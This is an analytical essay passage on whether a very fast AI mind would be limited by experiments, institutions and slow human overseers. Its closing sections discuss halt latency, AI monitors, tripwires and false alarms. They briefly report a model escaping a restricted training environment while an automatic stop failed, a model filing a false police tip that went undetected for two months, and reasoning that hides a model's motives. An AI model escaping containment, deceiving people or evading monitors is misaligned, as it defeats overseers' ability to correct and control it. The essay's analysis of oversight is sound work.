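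A commenter replied that people also gain from extra time, and perhaps gained more than programs did then, because they spend it on the lines of play that matter. Suppose that with one minute per move a program is rated 2500 and a person 2400, and that each doubling of the time adds 50 points for the program and 70 for the person. They are level at 32 minutes per move, and beyond that the person is stronger. To have this advantage, the person would need a larger gain per doubling, not just a faster brain.

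In the game of Go, how much a program gains from extra time to think depends on what it has learned. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (DeepMind, 2017) reports that the program AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead for a few seconds before each move, and 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without any search. Search could add more than 2,000 points because training had taught the network which moves to consider. An untrained program could in theory play perfect Go by trying every possible continuation, but no physically possible speed-up would let it finish.

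### Returns to longer reasoning

Language models also tend to do better when they reason for longer, up to a point. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop, which kept it reasoning and often led it to check its work. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. Adding the word more often soon stopped helping.

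In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much larger gain on the same competition. As it trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The training also taught the model better methods, so we can't credit the whole gain to longer reasoning. DeepSeek then had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7%, so parallel copies helped considerably, at least on these problems.

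Copies help when a single attempt sometimes succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred is right and a machine can recognise the right one, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed. If one in a million is right, the chance falls to 0.03%, and it is probably better to use the computing for a longer attempt.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, along with other tasks designed to mislead them. Accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer, in some cases because the irrelevant details distracted them. The researchers chose the tasks to expose such failures, so the results do not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

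The newest models still show a limit of this kind. Developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings, the model got its best overall score, 50, at "Xhigh" rather than "Max". Anthropic also reported Claude Fable 5.2's result on FrontierCode, a programming test, at Xhigh, although it used the highest setting for most other tests. Anthropic didn't explain the choice, which may have been partly due to cost.

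Even when more reasoning no longer improves a single answer, a faster model can be useful because people can ask it more questions. OpenAI's researchers often started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results the next morning. According to OpenAI, Ultrafast is starting to let them run several rounds in one working day. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher, told Cerebras that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. OpenAI and Cerebras both sell the service, and neither has published measurements of how much more work people complete with it.

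## Limits set by experiments, institutions and overseers

OpenAI's researchers can fit several rounds of experiments into one day because those experiments run on computers. A fast artificial mind that studied cells, bridges or medicines would have to wait for processes that faster chips do not speed up. It could still do a great deal before its supervisors noticed.

### Dim light and slow arms

One of two limits that Sandberg describes for any fast mind, however clever, is that a fast sensor gets little signal in each reading. If energy arrives at a rate I and the sensor takes f readings a second, each reading collects only I/f.

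Light arrives as photons at random moments, so a reading that collects N photons on average is typically off by √N. If a camera pixel receives 10,000 photons a second, one reading a second is typically off by 100 photons, or 1%. A thousand readings a second collect about ten photons each and are typically off by about three, or 32%. A fast mind could average a thousand readings to get back to 1%, but it would have to wait the full second. Brighter light or a larger sensor would reduce the error.

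The other limit is on acting. Large machinery responds slowly, and its response time tends to grow with its size L. Measured in processor cycles, the delay between a command and its effect is roughly

(2/v + K)Lf

where v is the speed of the signal, f is now the number of processor cycles per second, and K is the machine's response time per metre of size. A robot arm one metre long might take half a second to move. At a billion cycles a second, the signal's round trip takes about ten cycles and the movement takes 500 million. An arm one millimetre long would move in half a thousandth of a second. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person, the large arm would seem to take more than eight minutes and the small one half a second, about as long as a person's own arm takes. Such a mind would therefore do best with small equipment close by.

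### A week in the incubator

Biology involves much longer waits. Cells in a dish may need a week to grow before there is anything to measure. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person would experience that week as 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

If a biologist alternates a week of thinking with a week of growing cells, Amdahl's law means that faster thought can at most halve the time each round takes. But in one week, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster has time to plan a thousand rounds for different projects, while a person has time to plan one. Given a thousand laboratory benches and enough people or robots to tend them, its total output across those projects could be a thousand times greater than a person's.

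Extra benches can also shorten a single project, up to a point. Suppose researchers have to make three choices, each from ten options. Making them one at a time, waiting for each result before the next choice, takes three weeks and 30 dishes. Growing all 1,000 combinations at once takes one week. With ten choices, the step-by-step method takes ten weeks and 100 dishes, but the one-week method needs ten billion dishes.

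### The case that the world sets the pace

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argued that no mind could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about everything in print, because the data needed do not exist until somebody does the experiments. He did not expect simulation to remove the need for experiments, because a simulated body runs faster than a real one only if it leaves something out, and nobody knows beforehand what is safe to leave out.

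Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated by email whether the same limit applies to improving intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined an AI that used the human method of prediction on much better hardware and only reported its forecasts, as Google Maps reports a route. He doubted that even this machine could easily improve on its own method, because evolution had produced that method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world. A chess program can practise quickly because its programmers know all the rules of chess. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the entire world to learn general intelligence by practice.

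Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, gave four reasons to expect easy improvements. Human reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms, so it is probably far from the best possible. It evolved from unsuitable materials, in a body with many other functions. Evolution also selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. Finally, an artificial mind would have abilities people lack, such as following extremely long chains of inference, and could use them to find improvements people had missed.

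Karnofsky replied that his imagined machine would already have the last two advantages. He accepted the other two but was not sure they outweighed evolution's head start. He gave a substantial probability to each outcome, and later called the question a minor part of their disagreement.

AI developers have since overcome some of the difficulty Karnofsky raised. Language models learn largely from text, which contains the results of a great deal of human trial and error, so the models do not have to repeat it. Their trials are also shorter, since a one-week training run takes about 1/1,300 of a 25-year human generation. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, which is further evidence that improvement does not require a process as slow as evolution. But METR measured well-specified tasks. Karnofsky's doubt is more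 reasonable for skills that can be judged only over months of dealing with people, since each trial then takes months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, making useful products, and changing how people work. They expect the last to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they rearranged their factories around many small motors instead of one large engine.

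They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't learn how a system will behave without trying it in real conditions. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospital researchers checked it.

Sandberg makes a similar point about finding faults in software. If a fault appears about once in 10,000 hours of use, a thousand testers will probably find it within a day. If it appears only after a machine has been running for a year, adding testers won't reveal it sooner, and neither will a faster processor if the fault depends on people or the weather.

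### Ways to wait less

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that science needs so much data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he told a story about people who work out the physics of an outer universe from a few images that reach them years apart. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The information in the results limits what any mind can learn this way. Identifying one of k equally likely explanations takes log₂ k bits of information, or about 20 bits for a million explanations. A yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit. A photograph of the cells contains millions of bits, but most are irrelevant to the question. A better mind can choose measurements that contain more relevant information, and use more of it. But it can't extract information that isn't there. For example, the third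 frame of a video of a falling apple may look the same under Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's.

The history of general relativity gives some support to both sides. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity in 1915, so for 56 years the missing piece was an idea. The best-known test of the theory then had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919, which no amount of thought could have brought forward.

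Simulation can replace some experiments, especially when people have already done many similar ones. Working out the shape of a protein in the laboratory often takes months. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts most shapes in minutes or hours, and by 2022 it had done so for more than 200 million proteins. But it learned from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had determined over the previous five decades, so its success doesn't show that a machine could do without experiments.

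A fast mind could also choose work that involves little waiting. Proofs don't require lab experiments, which is one reason an AI system could settle the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in three days. We should therefore expect large gains in mathematics and software well before similar gains in medicine. Choosing such work doesn't help people whose questions require experiments, such as a doctor who needs to know whether a new drug damages the liver.

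### Tenfold as a middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two sides in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. He thinks slow experiments, missing data and human rules would prevent a larger gain at first, but that the AI would gradually find ways around many of them.

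Amodei mainly argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as new ways of measuring or editing cells, and that researchers could often have made them sooner. For example, biologists first noticed the DNA sequences behind CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but nobody turned the system into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years.

He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs about

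16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the typical variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25, who take far less time to recruit. But if doctors want to know whether the drug still works after five years, the trial takes at least five years at either strength.

The factor of ten is a judgment rather than a calculation. It is plausible if biology mainly lacks good ideas, but too high if most of the delay comes from growing cells and following patients.

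### Evidence from laboratories and clinics

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little design time can matter. The company settled on the vaccine's sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared, so instant design would have shortened that period by 0.6%.

Regulators sped up considerably, reviewing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine application in under three weeks, when a normal review takes most of a year. But they still wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and working faster could not shorten that wait.

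The evidence from AI-designed drugs is similar so far. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company went from the target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, when three or four years is more usual. Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the first test of the drug's effectiveness in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the drug works. More than three years passed between the first tests in people and the publication of these results, about twice as long as the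 design had taken.

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, shows how AI can save time at the start of a project. In 2025, it took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching and confirming the same idea, which they had not yet published. The comparison exaggerates the time saved, because the system could read the team's earlier work and did none of the experiments that confirmed the answer.

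AI has also begun to run experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates an automated laboratory, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 small reactions for making proteins outside living cells and had cut the cost of the protein by 40%. The system saved time by running many reactions in parallel, in six rounds of about 6,000 each, so it learned from results only six times.

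A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site found that the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with laboratory work done by hand. Among 153 novices, 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those who had only the internet. That difference could have been due to chance. Very few people in either group finished the main sequence of tasks, and the completion rates were about the same. Newer models might help more, though a novice would still need practice at handling cells.

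### A gap between system and overseer

These waits limit what a fast mind can achieve, but they don't necessarily make it easy to supervise, because it can send a thousand messages while an experiment runs. Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a system and whatever is supposed to control it. If the gap is large enough, the overseer is responding to a situation that no longer exists, as with the boat whose corrections come too late.

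He also describes how such gaps can widen without anyone intending it. The slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, so people who run fast systems have a reason to connect them to each other and leave humans out. Drone pilots already face a similar problem. As their equipment gets faster, they become the slowest part of the system and are blamed for the delay, although a morally responsible decision needs time.

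Societies have long managed activities that change at different speeds. Fashions change faster than policies, policies faster than laws, and laws faster than constitutions. Sandberg thinks this works as long as the people responsible for the slower activities can still observe and understand the faster ones. He suggests that the 2008 financial crisis happened partly because regulators did not understand the new financial products they were meant to supervise.

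In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended showing people film of a crowd slowed down about a hundredfold, to suggest how humans might look to a faster mind. At that rate a half-second footstep takes 50 seconds, and the people look almost like statues. Critch then asked viewers to imagine a speed difference of millions of times.

The film gives a fair idea of how reaction times compare at a hundredfold difference in speed. The larger figure comes from comparing transistors with neurons, which is a poor guide to how fast a model completes a thought. The film also leaves out everything the people did beforehand. A locked door stops a burglar however fast he moves, and slow overseers may likewise still have control if they made the important decisions before the fast system started.

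### Thirty-five seconds and two months

Part of an overseer's delay is the time between deciding to intervene and stopping a model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's wider safeguards, from training to public release.

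*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how OpenAI halts a job. When someone orders a halt, the job goes on a list of stopped jobs. When the job next requests output from a model, the software checks its permission and refuses the request. The software can take up to 35 seconds to detect a change because it checks a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

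A process has to look suspicious before anyone halts it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI stops a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

In October 2026, Fortune reported a much longer delay at Anthropic. One of the company's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", though they had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm.

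The table shows how much a single instance could write during each delay if it worked without stopping.

| Delay | At 50 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Halt order takes effect (35 seconds) | 1,750 | 35,000 |
| Staff review an alert (30 minutes) | 90,000 | 1.8 million |
| Detection and reporting (two months) | 260 million | 5.3 billion |

Thirty-five thousand tokens is about 26,000 words, or a third of a typical novel, and a thousand instances could write 35 million tokens in the same time. Risk doesn't depend only on the number of tokens, since a model could use them all on a harmless report or delete a database with a dozen. The last row only illustrates scale, because Claude had probably finished its task soon after sending the tip.

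In both cases, the time before the order matters more than the time needed to carry it out. If staff use the full 30 minutes, an instant halt would shorten the total delay by only 2%. In Philadelphia, it would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The halt becomes the bottleneck only when detection is very fast. If an automatic monitor found a problem and ordered a stop within one second, the halt system would account for 35 of the 36 seconds of delay, which is a good reason for OpenAI to improve it now.

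### Limits, halts and monitors

Overseers who can't react in time have to rely on arrangements they made earlier or on machines that react for them. Before a system starts, they can limit what it will be able to do. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection. If it has no gaps, such a limit works equally well however fast the system thinks.

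Limits set in advance depend on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. People needed time to make these changes, and the model could stay paused while they did.

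OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document the evidence for safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict.

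Designing an automatic halt requires foreseeing only a sign of a fault, not the exact fault. Tallinn suggested the idea to Karnofsky in 2011 under the name "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from the expected norms. Like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, these mechanisms can react to the wrong sign or miss the right one. They can also fail outright. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and an automatic stop did not work.

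Control Room addresses this kind of failure by refusing all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. A fault in the control system can therefore stop harmless research. Cutting off a model's output also can't undo an email it has already sent, and would not by itself stop a separate program the model had started.

AI monitors come closest to matching the speed of the system they watch. They read a model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. This takes considerable computing power, as the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates. The article also reports a warning from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor could therefore read all of the reasoning in time and still miss a problem.

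False alarms can also bring back the delay of human review. Suppose models take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,010 alerts, only one in a hundred of them real. At half an hour each, reviewing them would keep 63 people busy for an eight-hour day. If the models became ten times faster and took ten times as many actions, the review would need 630 people. The company could hire them, accept more halts, or make the monitor less sensitive and miss some of the harmful actions. It could also have a second AI check the alerts, but a model trained in a similar way might well make the same mistakes as the first.
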